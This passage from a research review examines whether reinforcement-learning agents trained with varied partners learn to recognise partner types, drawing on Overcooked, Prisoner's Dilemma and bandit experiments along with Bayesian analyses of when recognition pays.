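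When Jha and colleagues combined varied partners with varied kitchens by adding Yan and colleagues' method to their own, the average cross-play score in the standard kitchens fell from 130.5 to 28.2. They attribute this to noisier training, which would probably need larger networks and more time, so the result doesn't show that the two kinds of variety are incompatible. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) responds to this failure by looking for techniques that can handle both. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) argues that agents trained in varied environments still need partners whose behaviour is both diverse and structured. It reports better play with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked after training with partners produced by blocking off certain states.

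### Preparing for a partner who stops working

Qu and colleagues look for generality in a different place. They want strategies that are insensitive to changes in a partner's behaviour, and instead of collecting many partners they have the agent prepare for bad versions of the one it has. They call this *strategic risk aversion*. If x is the agent's strategy and y its partner's, the agent maximises

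min over p of { U(x, p) + (1/τ) · KL(p, y) }

where U is its expected payoff. An imaginary adversary replaces the partner's strategy y with some other strategy p, chosen to hurt the agent. KL measures how far p departs from y, and the adversary pays a penalty for that departure. When τ is close to zero, the penalty is so heavy that the agent simply plays against its actual partner. As τ grows, the agent prepares for worse and worse deviations.

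A game from their analysis shows what this does. Two players each decide whether to work. Both receive 1 point if at least one of them works, and a player who works loses 0.4. If the partner works 90% of the time, a player who stays idle expects 0.9 points and one who works gets 0.6 for certain, so an ordinary learner becomes idle. With τ at 10, the adversary responds to an idle player by substituting a partner who almost never works, and incurs a penalty of about 0.23, so being idle is worth only 0.23. The player therefore works, which is still worth 0.6 whatever the partner does. With τ at 1, being idle would still be worth about 0.84, so that much risk aversion isn't enough to make the player work. Qu and colleagues prove that sufficiently high risk aversion rules out any given degree of free-riding at equilibrium in two-player games of this type.

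Free-riding is a problem with unfamiliar partners because an idle agent scores well only when its partner does the work. Qu and colleagues tested their method in a small Overcooked-like kitchen, where handling onions earned a shared reward and each agent was penalised for its own movements and collisions. Under ordinary training, one cook always ended up working while the other stood by, and two cooks who had both learned to stand by got little done when paired. With τ at 10, both cooks contributed, and they did as well with strangers as with their training partners. In a game of tag with two chasers and a runner, the risk-averse chasers scored slightly lower with their training partners but kept nearly all of that score with unfamiliar ones.

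They also tried the method on small language models that solve school mathematics problems in pairs. The two models answer separately, read each other's answers and revise their own twice. In all six pairings of separately trained models, risk-averse training raised the share of problems that both got right. The largest rise was from 71.1% to 84.8% and the smallest from 60.5% to 62.2%. The trained model's accuracy also rose when it worked with an untrained, less reliable one, in one case from 55.2% to 63.2%.

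These results show that an agent can become more robust to unfamiliar partners without training with a varied population. The comparison was with ordinary independent training, so it doesn't establish whether this agent does better than one trained with varied partners. The theory also assumes much of what is in dispute, because for games that last many steps it covers only policies that depend on the current state.

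### Kitchens where no fixed policy can succeed

The main objection to the general-policy view comes from Gessler and colleagues themselves. After concluding that the original Overcooked mostly tests coverage, they built new kitchens in which coverage would not be enough. Each cook sees only two cells in every direction. There are two possible recipes, and only one cook can see the sign showing which is wanted. The recipe is redrawn after each delivery. A correct dish earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20.

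The new kitchens come in three kinds, each with a simple and a more complex layout. In the *grounded coordination* kitchens, the informed cook can take a small penalty to press a button that shows its partner the recipe. A fixed policy can work here, since pressing the button helps any partner. In the *demo cook* kitchens, the uninformed cook has to watch which ingredient its partner puts in the pot.

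The *test-time protocol* kitchens have no button. The informed cook can put an onion on a counter as a signal, but a stranger can't know whether this means "make onion soup" or the opposite. A stranger who guesses will gain 20 points half the time and lose 20 the other half, for an average of zero. However, both cooks can tell when a delivery has succeeded. If the stranger took the onion to mean onion soup and the delivery succeeded, it can read the next signal the same way. To do better than guessing, the pair has to establish a code during the game and remember it.

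An agent that did this would be like the Bob who remembers his partner's code. It could use the same rule to learn a code with every partner, but its policy would not be identity-invariant.

Gessler and colleagues tested four training methods, training ten agents with each. All the agents now had recurrent networks. One method, *other-play*, comes from Hu and colleagues. It randomly swaps the two ingredients in what each agent sees during training, so that a pair can't rely on an arbitrary code such as "an onion on the counter means broccoli". The table gives average cross-play scores.

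| Kitchen | Self-play | Self-play from stored states | Other-play | Fictitious co-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded coordination, simple | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Grounded coordination, ring | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
| Test-time protocol, simple | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Test-time protocol, wide | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
| Demo cook, simple | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
| Demo cook, wide | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

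In the test-time protocol kitchens, self-play agents scored 145 and 194 with copies of themselves but well below zero with strangers, because they misread signals and kept delivering the wrong soup. Stored starting states helped a little. Other-play discouraged private codes but did not lead the agents to form new ones during play, and its scores were close to what guessing would earn. Fictitious co-play did best, but its score of 23 was little more than the reward for one correct dish. Coverage still helped in the simple demo kitchen, where stored starting states tripled the cross-play score.

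The objection therefore shows that a fixed policy is not enough for every cooperative task, but not that varied partners teach an agent to recognise them. The fictitious co-play agents had memory and a varied pool of partners, yet they made little progress where recognising partners would have helped. Gessler and colleagues note that the pool was small, with eight self-play agents and three checkpoints of each, and that a larger one might help.

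The way cross-play was measured also makes the fictitious co-play scores hard to interpret. Each of these agents trained with frozen partners that each had its own code, so learning to read a partner's code would have helped it. In the test, it was paired with another fictitious co-play agent, which may have had no settled code. An agent that had learned to tell its training partners apart could therefore have scored just as badly.

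## The case for partner recognition

Probability theory gives a reason to expect that agents trained with varied partners will learn to tell them apart, despite the low scores of fictitious co-play in Gessler and colleagues' hardest kitchens. The agent needs only memory and partners who call for different strategies, without a special module or a reward for recognition.

### Why average return rewards inference

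Suppose that training partners come in several types, z, with probabilities p(z), and that the agent does not know which type it has. After a history h, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each type:

b(z | h) ∝ p(z) × Π_τ π_z(a_τ | h_τ)

The product runs over the partner's moves so far. Each factor is the probability that a partner of type z would have made the move a_τ at that point in the game. The sign ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The agent's own moves do not appear in the product because the agent chose them without knowing z.

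For example, suppose half of the partners go clockwise at a fork in the kitchen 80% of the time, and the other half do so 30% of the time. The probability of going clockwise three times in a row is 0.8³ = 0.512 for the first type and 0.3³ = 0.027 for the second. If a partner does this, the probability that it is the first type rises from 50% to 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.027) ≈ 95%.

Now take all the training episodes in which the agent has seen the same history h. In a fraction b(z | h) of them, its partner is of type z. The action that earns the most on average across these episodes is the one that maximises

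Σ_z b(z | h) · Q_z(h, a)

where Q_z(h, a) is the reward the agent can still expect with partner z if it takes action a now and then plays as well as it can without being told z. A policy with the highest average return has to choose well after every history it meets, so it must act as if it had calculated b. Training for average return therefore rewards inference, even though nothing in the objective mentions it.

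In Ni and colleagues' guessing game, Bob can score much higher by inferring which code Alice uses. Suppose each Alice pairs the four numbers with the four signals one to one, and all 24 possible codes are equally likely. A Bob who ignores the history bails out and scores 0. A Bob who remembers it rules out 18 of the 24 codes after one round, and knows the whole code once he has seen three different signals. If he guesses only when the odds are in his favour, he can expect about 13 points over the 16 rounds, compared with 16 if he knew the code from the start.

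In that game, Bob learns the true number whatever he does. In other games, an agent may have to give up some reward to find out how its partner responds. The formula covers this case too, because Q_z includes the later rewards that better information makes possible.

An agent can act on a belief about its partner without a list of named types. It can group together all partners for whom the same response is best, and if one response is best for every partner, the belief is of no use. The view that partner recognition depends on the task starts from this last case.

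### Proofs and observations

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the general argument. *Meta-learning* here means training a network with memory on many tasks, so that it can adapt to a new one within an episode while its weights stay fixed. In the basic case, the network predicts the next observation in a sequence produced by a hidden source. Each episode has a new source, and the network is never told which, so it can improve its predictions only by using what it has already observed. A frozen partner fits this description, since it is a hidden part of the ego agent's environment.

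Their coin example shows why training on an average does not have to produce average behaviour. Each episode uses a coin with an unknown bias, and all biases are equally likely. Averaged over all the coins, heads comes up half the time. But after n tosses with k heads, the best prediction for the next toss is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

so seven heads in ten tosses raise the predicted chance of heads to two thirds. Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on sequences of ten tosses, and its memory states formed a pattern much like that of an ideal counter of heads and tails.

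Ortega and colleagues show mathematically that the predictor with the lowest expected loss is the Bayesian one, which weights each possible source by its probability given the evidence. A real network will match this predictor only if it can represent it, has enough training data and reaches the minimum of the loss. They call the assumption that it reaches the minimum "very strong". In the worst case, the number of histories a network must treat differently grows exponentially with the length of the episode.

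Agents that act face a further difficulty, because their training data depend on a policy that is still changing. Ortega and colleagues' Bayesian analysis assumes that the policy has stopped improving. They also note that finding equilibrium strategies in games may require training several agents at once, so the basic argument does not cover partners who are also learning.

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the theory on 14 tasks simple enough that the best possible behaviour could be calculated. Ten were prediction tasks and four were two-armed bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts and has to balance testing both against using the one that looks better. Episodes lasted 20 steps. Across ten training runs per task, the trained networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal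 agent.

The researchers also compared how the networks and the optimal agent tracked evidence. They could translate a network's memory into the optimal agent's running tallies and still reproduce the network's outputs. Translating the tallies into network memory was less accurate, probably because the networks also stored irrelevant details, such as the order of heads and tails. In the bandit tasks, even untrained networks had memory states that matched the tallies fairly well, so finding partner information in a recurrent agent's memory may not show that the agent learned to track its partners.

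None of these tasks involved another player. Mikulik and colleagues add that in more complex tasks the network may be unable to represent the best policy, or training may not converge to it. The mathematics therefore describes the result of perfect training, and the experiments show that ordinary training reached that result in small tasks.

### Classifiers built by hand

In an older approach, the designer specifies the inference method instead of leaving the agent to learn it in training. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015) describe one such method, Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA), in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*. The designer lists partner types, each specifying how a partner would act after any history. HBA updates the probability of each type with the formula above, then plans ahead and picks the action with the highest expected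 payoff. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) uses HBA as the general description of type-based methods.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy draw on a theorem that Kalai and Lehrer published in 1993. Under this theorem, the agent will eventually predict the partner's play correctly if the partner's type is fixed and the agent never gives the true type a probability of zero. The agent may still not identify the type, because two types may act alike in every situation that comes up. In that case, it can predict the partner's play without distinguishing them.

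HBA also played against people at a public science exhibition. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, it influenced what its human opponents expected of it, and both sides ended up cooperating. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, it won significantly more often than the human participants, using a version of its belief about the opponent's type that can adjust quickly when that type changes.

The method depends on its list of partner types. *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs over Policy Types* (2019) assumes that the partner's true type is always on the list, while *E-HBA* (2019) allows for a partner who matches none of the types. In that case, the probabilities of the listed types still add up to 1, so the agent can become almost certain of the best-fitting type even though it is wrong. To address this, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy add a type that learns the partner's behaviour from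 observation. In Barrett and Stone's PLASTIC, the agent instead keeps what it learned with earlier teammates and uses whatever best explains the new one.

Ni and colleagues automate both the list and the choice. They begin with ten pairs of agents, each trained together with its own randomly altered rewards. To measure how alike two pairs A and B are, they exchange partners between them:

s(A, B) = [ J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂) ] / [ J(A₁, A₂) + J(B₁, B₂) ]

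The numerator is the pairs' score after the exchange, and the denominator is their score with their own partners. A value near 1 means the two pairs are interchangeable, and a value near 0 means they are incompatible. A clustering algorithm then sorts the pairs into groups and sets the number of groups. In a kitchen called Large Room, it produced three. The researchers train one best response for each group.

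To choose among these policies during play, the agent uses networks that predict the partner's next subgoal from a list of 44, such as collecting an onion or delivering a dish. A general network is trained on all the groups and adjusts its predictions to what the partner has done so far. Each of the other networks is trained on a single group. The agent selects the group whose network's predictions have most closely matched those of the general network, and plays that group's best response. At the start of an episode it has no evidence, so it picks a policy at random.

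Ni and colleagues tested this agent with ten unfamiliar partners in seven kitchens. In six of the kitchens, it did at least as well as a single policy trained with all the training partners. When the cooks could see only part of the kitchen, it did so in all seven. The researchers also varied the number of training partners from 5 to 75 in Counter Circuit. Both agents improved with more partners, but the one that sorted them improved more.

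They attribute the difference to how hard each policy is to learn. To adapt, a single network has to learn several ways of playing and also remember the evidence that tells it which to use. A reasonable compromise is easier to find, and once training finds one, small changes may only make it worse. If so, an agent can have memory, varied partners and a reward for recognition and still fail to learn to recognise its partners.

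The experiment doesn't prove that this happened. The agent that sorted its partners had several specialist networks, while the single policy had one, and we can't tell from their scores whether the single policy ignored its partners or recognised them imperfectly. A rival method that chose among specialists by Bayesian updating also complicates the comparison. It matched the actions of the unfamiliar partner's own training partner more often than Ni and colleagues' agent did, but scored lower on average.

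### Teaching recognition directly

In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) give each simulated partner hidden preferences, in the form of rewards for certain game events, and train a best response alongside it. They then use recorded games to train a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. Each training example contains a record of past games between a partner and its best response, a separate game state, and the action the best response would take in that state. The transformer learns to predict that action. Because the state doesn't continue the recorded games, the transformer has to infer the kind of partner from the record. This method doesn't use a list of types or rely on reward alone to lead to inference.

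The record starts empty with each new partner and fills with the agent's own games, so the agent adapts from one game to the next while its weights stay fixed. Wang and colleagues report that the agent consistently outperformed population-based methods in Overcooked and in a football simulation. They also criticise earlier recognition methods, including one that can fail when a partner behaves in a new way because it matches new partners to those seen in training.

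Ortega and colleagues describe a similar scheme, in which a network learns to imitate experts who already know the hidden type. Ideally, the network takes each action with the probability, given the evidence, that the expert would choose it. Because an expert who knows its partner's type never needs to test the partner, the network sees no examples of testing. Ortega and colleagues also ensure that the past moves in the record are the network's own, because an expert's moves give away information about the type. The records used to train CooT, however, contain the best response's moves. The transformer may therefore learn to infer the partner's type partly from those moves, which are missing from the record when the agent plays with someone new.

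### Recognition in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The agents in Weis and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma have no built-in classifier, no expert to imitate and no partner identifiers. They play half their games against other learners and half against fixed strategies. Each fixed strategy has five probabilities of cooperating, which the researchers draw at random between 0 and 1.

Weis and colleagues tried two learning methods. *Advantage actor-critic* (A2C) is a standard form of reinforcement learning. *Predictive policy improvement*, their own method, trains a network to predict how the game will continue, uses it to simulate 15 rounds ahead, and favours moves that lead to higher rewards. With both methods, agents trained in the mixed population ended up cooperating with one another. To find out why, the researchers broke the process into steps.

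First, they trained an agent against fixed strategies only, and it learned to adapt to each opponent within a game. The right response can differ sharply between opponents. If an opponent cooperates half the time regardless of what the agent does, then on average defecting earns 1 point a round and cooperating earns nothing. If an opponent copies the agent's previous move, steady cooperation earns 1 point a round and steady defection almost nothing. An agent without identifiers has to play a few rounds to tell these opponents apart.

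Next, they froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned *extortion*, a kind of strategy that Press and Dyson described in 2012. An extortioner makes cooperation its opponent's best option but keeps most of the gain. Consider a player with these probabilities of cooperating:

| Previous round | Probability of cooperating |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 0.8 |
| Only the extortioner defected | 0.5 |
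| Only the opponent defected | 0.3 |
| Both defected | 0 |

If the opponent always defects, both players soon get nothing. If it always cooperates, it averages 0.43 points a round while the extortioner averages 1.29. An opponent that seeks the highest reward will therefore cooperate, even though the extortioner gets three times as much.

This kind of extortion works only on an opponent that adapts, because a fixed strategy doesn't respond to incentives. The ability that helped the first agent against fixed strategies also made it open to extortion. The extortioner in the table needs to remember only the previous round and keeps no record of who its opponent is. In the experiment, the new agent earned about 0.9 a round with the predictive method and about 1.25 with A2C. Steady mutual cooperation would have earned it 1.

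Finally, Weis and colleagues trained two extortioners against each other. Two copies of the player in the table would get stuck in mutual defection, where each could gain by becoming more cooperative. In the experiment, each agent drew the other towards cooperation within a game, and the weight updates between games reinforced the change.

In the mixed population, all of this happened during the same training. Before training settled, agents tried to extort their opponents at the start of each game, and cooperation between learners then rose as the game went on. Agents mostly defected against opponents they identified as fixed strategies that did not reciprocate, so they were treating kinds of partner differently based on behaviour alone.

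### Why identifying the opponent led to defection

Weis and colleagues tested this explanation by removing parts of the set-up. When agents trained only with another learner, and so no longer met the varied strategies that had made it worthwhile to study an opponent, they ended in mutual defection. For the predictive method, the researchers also prepared the network with random moves instead of games between fixed strategies. The A2C result is easier to interpret because only the opponents changed.

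In the other test, fixed opponents remained in the training pool, but agents received information about their opponent before the first round. They received a fixed opponent's complete strategy, as the log probabilities of cooperating and defecting in each situation, or a row of zeros if the opponent was another learner. These agents also ended in mutual defection, although they could perfectly distinguish fixed opponents from learners.

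With this information, the agent doesn't need to learn from its opponent's behaviour. When it has a fixed opponent's whole strategy, it can choose the best response at once. It can also recognise a learner from the row of zeros, and so keep a separate way of playing for learners, shaped only by games between learners. Those games are effectively the same as games in the population without fixed opponents, which ends in defection.

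An agent that is not told who it is playing has to open every game in the same way. It learns to watch its opponent and adjust, because this works well against fixed strategies, and it does the same against other learners. Because it adjusts, another learner can extort it, and this starts the move towards cooperation. The cooperation therefore depends on agents having to work out who they are playing.

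The test doesn't show which part of the information caused agents to defect. It gave them a fixed opponent's entire strategy and also separated learners from fixed opponents. A label of only "learner" or "fixed" would separate the two groups but leave the agent to infer which fixed strategy it faced. Agents given this label should still defect if separation is enough to cause defection, but they might cooperate if the cause is that agents no longer practise inference.

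### Objections

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a very small game. A player has two possible moves, the fixed opponents look back only one round, and 100 rounds give an agent plenty of evidence. In a kitchen, a partner's habits may not show until much of the episode is over. Even in the small game, the result was not fully stable. When Weis and colleagues trained two A2C extortioners against each other, the agents first moved towards cooperation, but in some runs they fell back into defection. Weis and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, the predictive method has stable end points, but this does not guarantee that agents cooperate there.

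The Bayesian argument describes the best policy, but training may stop well short of it. Ni and colleagues give one reason in their account of the easy compromise. Even a perfectly trained agent would be optimal only for its training population. Ortega and colleagues warn that strategies trained on average performance are brittle when the agent's model of the world is wrong.

Partners who adapt cause a different problem. In *Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) used a version of Overcooked in which the two cooks must work together and can complete the task in more than one way. They first trained simulated humans with a set of fixed robot partners. The simulated humans learned to wait until the robot's actions showed which type it was. This is what we would expect from the Bayesian argument when a wrong guess is worse than a short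 delay.

Waiting is less useful when the partner is waiting too. Biswas and colleagues paired several agents with eight unfamiliar partners who also adapted by waiting. A generalist policy succeeded in 57.5% of episodes, and three established methods that model the partner did no better, averaging 55%, 45% and 0%. The agents trained by these methods kept switching between recipes and never settled on one with their partner.

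Biswas and colleagues trained their own agent with the simulated humans who wait, and it succeeded in 90% of episodes. It learned to commit to a recipe first and let its partner follow. The agent can use a learned summary of the history to track its partner, but committing first would suit any partner who waits.

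## The case that the task decides

According to the third position, whether an agent learns to recognise its partners depends on the task. In the Button Game, once Bob has practised with every bulb, knowing which Alice he is playing with doesn't help him. In Ni and colleagues' guessing game, however, he can score only by learning his partner's code. An agent with memory should learn recognition if partner types call for different actions, the agent can find out which type it has, and enough of the interaction remains for it to use that information. If any of these conditions fails, the agent should settle on a general policy, however varied its training partners are.

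### When recognition pays

Suppose half of all partners always play Left and the other half always play Right. In each round, the ego agent earns 1 if it makes the same move as its partner and 0 if it doesn't. It can also take a safe action, which earns s with any partner but reveals nothing about the partner's type. The agent plays T rounds with each partner.

If the agent always plays safe, it earns sT. It can instead test its partner by playing Left in the first round. This earns 0.5 on average, because half of the partners match, and the result reveals the partner's type. The agent can then match its partner in all of the remaining T − 1 rounds, for a total of T − 0.5. Testing is better when

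T − 0.5 > sT, or T > 0.5 / (1 − s)

| Safe payoff s | Rounds needed before testing pays | Safe play over 20 rounds | Testing first over 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2 | 14 | 19.5 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 18 | 19.5 |
| 0.95 | 11 | 19 | 19.5 |
| 0.99 | 51 | 19.8 | 19.5 |
| 1 | never | 20 | 19.5 |

The partners are equally varied in every row. Over 20 rounds, a perfectly trained agent would learn to tell them apart in the first three rows and treat them all alike in the last two. Two researchers who used the same partners but different safe payoffs could therefore reach opposite conclusions about what varied partners teach.

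In the last row, the agent no longer needs different actions for different types, because the safe action is as good as a match. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) defines a *coverage set* as a set of policies that includes at least one best response to every possible teammate. It is a *minimum* coverage set if removing any policy would leave some teammate without a best response. Playing safe is a minimum coverage set by itself when s is 1, but the set must contain both Left and Right when s is below 1, whether s is 0.7 or 0.99. The set therefore shows whether the agent can gain anything by recognising its partner's type, but not whether that gain outweighs what the agent loses by testing its partner.

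An agent loses more by testing partners who are less predictable. Suppose each partner plays its favourite side only 80% of the time and s is 0.7. After one round, an agent that copies the partner's last move will match with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, which is less than the 0.7 it would earn by playing safe, so one observation is no longer enough. The agent could test for two rounds, then play the partner's side if both moves were the same and play safe if they differed. The two tests earn 0.5 + 0.68 = 1.18, and each later round earns 0.744 on average. This plan beats safe play only after more than 7 rounds, compared with 2 rounds for perfectly predictable partners. An agent that kept updating its estimate would do slightly better.

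The position can become circular if researchers call recognition useful whenever it appears and useless whenever it doesn't. To avoid this, they can calculate beforehand the most that recognition could be worth:

Σ_z p(z) · max_π J(π, z) − max_{π₀} Σ_z p(z) · J(π₀, z)

The first term is the average return of specialist policies that are given their partner's type at the start. The second is the return of the best policy π₀ that treats all partners alike. In the illustration, with s at 0.5 or more, the difference is (1 − s)T. If the difference is close to zero, training can't reward recognition much. If it is large, recognition may still not increase the return, because the agent has to find out its partner's type for itself.

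### Training near the threshold

The calculation describes the best possible policy, which training may not reach. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) studied a similar choice with a single agent. In each episode, the agent makes T pulls, choosing between two slot machines each time. One machine always pays 0. The other has an average payout μ, which is fixed within an episode but varies between episodes around a mean of −1. The spread of μ across episodes, σ_p, corresponds to variety among partners. Payouts also vary from pull to pull by an amount σ_l, which determines how hard μ is to estimate.

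If the agent tries the uncertain machine n times and then chooses, it can expect to earn

−n + E[(T − n) · μ · P(μ̂ > 0)]

where μ̂ is its estimate of μ after the trials. The first term is the average cost of testing. The second is the benefit of using the machine for the rest of the episode if it looks worthwhile.

Lange and Sprekeler found a sharp boundary between conditions where the agent should explore and those where it should never try the uncertain machine. Longer episodes made exploring worthwhile in more cases. The recurrent networks they trained on the task followed the same pattern. A network trained where exploring wasn't worthwhile chose the safe machine every time, even in test episodes where the other machine was better.

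The task determined the result in clear cases, but in close ones the result also depended on the network's initial conditions. The researchers trained 1,000 networks, each with different initial conditions, on a close case where exploring was theoretically the better strategy. Some learned to explore, but others never tried the uncertain machine. Ni and colleagues' account of why a single network may settle for an easy compromise suggests that initial conditions would also matter when training with partners.

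Lange and Sprekeler also trained agents to search a maze with a small reward in a fixed place and larger ones in places that changed between episodes. Agents trained in short episodes kept returning to the small reward, while agents trained in longer ones explored. When the researchers tested all the agents in 100-step episodes, those trained in shorter episodes did worse. If the same applies to partners, an agent trained in brief encounters may never learn to test a partner, and won't start doing so in a longer encounter later.

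### Partners with different strengths

Mon-Williams and colleagues examined the conditional position in Overcooked, with partners who had separate speeds for preparing ingredients and serving soup. The researchers set these speeds by making the partner wait between actions. In training, they drew the two waiting times independently from 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9 steps. The ego agent waited 2 steps between actions in both jobs.

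The ego agent controlled its partner's job, so it had a reason to learn about that partner. For example, a partner who prepares quickly but serves slowly should spend most of the episode preparing. The agent had an ordinary recurrent network and received rewards for delivering soup, with extra rewards for intermediate steps early in training. It had no dedicated module for modelling partners, and no part of its reward depended on predicting what they would do.

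The researchers compared this agent with three others:

| Agent | Memory | Varied partners | Control over partner's job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | yes | yes | yes |
| Feed-forward | no | yes | yes |
| Single-partner | yes | no | yes |
| No-influence | yes | yes | no |

Across five kitchens, the full version delivered more soup than the feed-forward and single-partner agents, and was better at giving partners the job they were faster at. Partner variety and memory therefore both helped when the agent could act on what it learned.

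To find out what the recurrent agents' memories contained, Mon-Williams and colleagues paired the full, single-partner and no-influence agents with 46 partners. They then trained linear probes to predict each partner's speed from the agent's internal state, averaged from the start of the episode to a given step. At the first step, these probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers. The probes' accuracy rose as the episode went on and was highest for the full agent.

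Partner speed was hardest to read from the no-influence agent's memory, harder even than from the single-partner agent's. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that variety alone teaches recognition, because the no-influence agent had memory and had trained with the full range of partners, but couldn't use their speeds to divide up the work.

Control may also have made partner speed easier to read for other reasons. The no-influence agent's partner changed jobs halfway through, so until then the agent could see only one of its two speeds. An agent with control could try its partner at both jobs early on. Its memory may also have reflected its own decisions. If it moves slow servers to preparing, a probe that detects which job the partner has been doing will also predict speed. Running all three networks on recordings of the same episodes would help distinguish these explanations from a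 difference in what the agents had learned to remember.

The result also comes from a small number of agents. The researchers trained each version five times per kitchen and kept the run with the highest return, so the result shows what training can produce, but not how reliably it does so.

Mon-Williams and colleagues' faster ego agent settled on a policy that didn't depend on its partner, which also fits the view that the task decides whether an agent learns to recognise partner types. An agent that can do most of the task alone gains little from knowing its partner's type, like the player with a high safe payoff. They mention this result when explaining their choice of speed and don't give scores for it. They add that slower agents struggled to learn an effective policy.

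### Agents that can't see their partners

In another experiment, Mon-Williams and colleagues used "blind" ego agents, which could observe little beyond their own position, the direction they faced and what they were holding. They could not see where their partner was or what it was doing. The partner only prepared ingredients, so there were no jobs to assign. The researchers varied partners' competence by making some act at random more often than others.

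A blind agent still has a reason to find out how competent its partner is, because it can leave the onions alone if the partner is good but has to do more of the preparing if the partner is bad. Recognition is therefore useful whenever the agent's best action depends on the partner, even if the agent has no direct control over the partner.

The researchers tested the blind agents in five kitchens with six new partners. Three of the partners acted at random no more than 10% of the time, and the other three did so at least 90% of the time. Recurrent agents trained with varied partners delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for recurrent agents trained with one partner and 1.08 for feed-forward agents.

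The low feed-forward score is weak evidence about partner modelling, because a cook that can't see the pot needs memory to keep track of the soup, whoever its partner is. The difference between 9.43 and 5.8 is more informative, since both agents had memory, but it could come from recognising the partner or from practice with a wider range of kitchen states. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that the blind agents had developed structured models of their partners, but they report no probe results for this experiment, only scores, which can't show what an agent has stored.

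### Information an agent has and information it uses

Probes have the opposite limitation, since they may find information that an agent does not use. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes a common belief that a simple linear probe finds the features a network uses, whereas a more complex probe may find features the network ignores. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into the inner workings of neural networks, gives a reason for more caution about probes in general: a network can retain information from earlier processing that later steps never use.

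The mismatch can go in either direction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied networks that count objects in pictures. Probes could read the count from certain parts of the final layer, but replacing the activity there with activity from another picture didn't change the answer. In a middle layer, similar replacements did change the answer, although probes found little information about the count there.

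Mon-Williams and colleagues found some behavioural evidence that their agent responds to partner speed. It tends to give partners the right job, and it reassigns jobs after a switch in partner type halfway through the episode. In the three kitchens where they tested the switch, the agent's internal state also moved from the region typical of the first type towards that of the second.

A much simpler rule could produce all of this. The agent could leave its partner in a job while work is getting done and change the partner's job when progress stalls. Partners would then spend more time on the job they were faster at, and the agent would recover after a switch. The agent's memory of recent progress would also reflect the partner's speed, but the agent would not need to estimate the partner's speed at each job and compare the two.

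Changing the agent's memory directly could distinguish these explanations. An experimenter could take the memory from an episode with a fast preparer and insert it into an episode with a fast server. If the agent then assigned the wrong job, the inserted memory must contain information that affects its decisions. Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest a related experiment for future work, in which an agent starts an episode with the memory it had at the end of an earlier one with the same partner.

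A similar intervention worked in a physical simulation. In *Shaping Persistent Representations from Independent Interactions*, Dai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict the movement of two balls joined by a spring. The networks could use a summary of an earlier episode to infer properties such as mass and drag. When the researchers replaced this summary with one from a system with different properties, while keeping the starting position and applied forces fixed, the predictions shifted towards the other system's physics. They stress that information can be accessible even if changing it doesn't affect predictions, and that changing it can affect predictions even if using it doesn't reduce error.

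### The same kitchen with a different partner

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* comes closer to showing that an agent uses information about its partner in Overcooked. Its agent trained in many different kitchens with partners saved at early, middle and late stages of their own training. A linear classifier could identify the partner's stage from the agent's internal state, and its accuracy improved as the episode went on. The researchers didn't find this in an agent trained by self-play across kitchens.

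They then compared the agent's actions in the same kitchen state with partners from different stages. They recorded 8,000 episodes and selected states that the agent had visited more than ten times with partners of every stage, leaving out the first ten steps of each episode. For each state s, they calculated

I(A; Z | S = s) = (1/3) Σ_z KL( π(a | s, z) ‖ π̄(a | s) )

Here z is the partner's training stage, π(a | s, z) gives the agent's average action probabilities with partners from that stage, and π̄ is the average over the three stages. KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the agent acted the same way with partners from every stage, the result would be zero, apart from sampling noise. To allow for that noise, the researchers randomly reassigned the stage labels 1,000 times and recalculated the result each time. The value with the real labels was significantly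 higher than with the reassigned labels for every agent in all five standard kitchens.

In one state in Coordination Ring, the upper pot held two onions and the right-hand pot held one. The agent was carrying an onion and standing near the right-hand pot. With a well-trained partner, it usually put the onion in that pot, presumably leaving the upper pot for its partner to finish. With a poorly trained partner, it was more likely to take the onion to the upper pot, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

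This test holds the current situation fixed, so it directly tests whether the policy acts the same whoever its partner is. If the recorded state included everything the agent could see, the differences must have come from its memory. That memory may have held an estimate of the partner's skill, but it may instead have held where the partner had just been heading, or a plan the agent was partway through. The researchers compared naturally occurring episodes and did not change the agent's internal state.

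The agent was also trained to predict the next state of the kitchen, which depends partly on what its partner does. This encouraged it to store information about its partner even when that information didn't help it make soup. The experiment is therefore better evidence that an agent can act on such information than that it would learn to acquire it if trained only on task rewards.

### Partners who can change convention

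The partners in these experiments differed mainly in speed or competence, but partners can also differ in whether they are willing or able to change their behaviour. For example, someone joining a kitchen may find the cooks using an inefficient routine. If the cooks know only that routine, the newcomer should follow it, but if they also know a better one, the newcomer should try to get them to use it.

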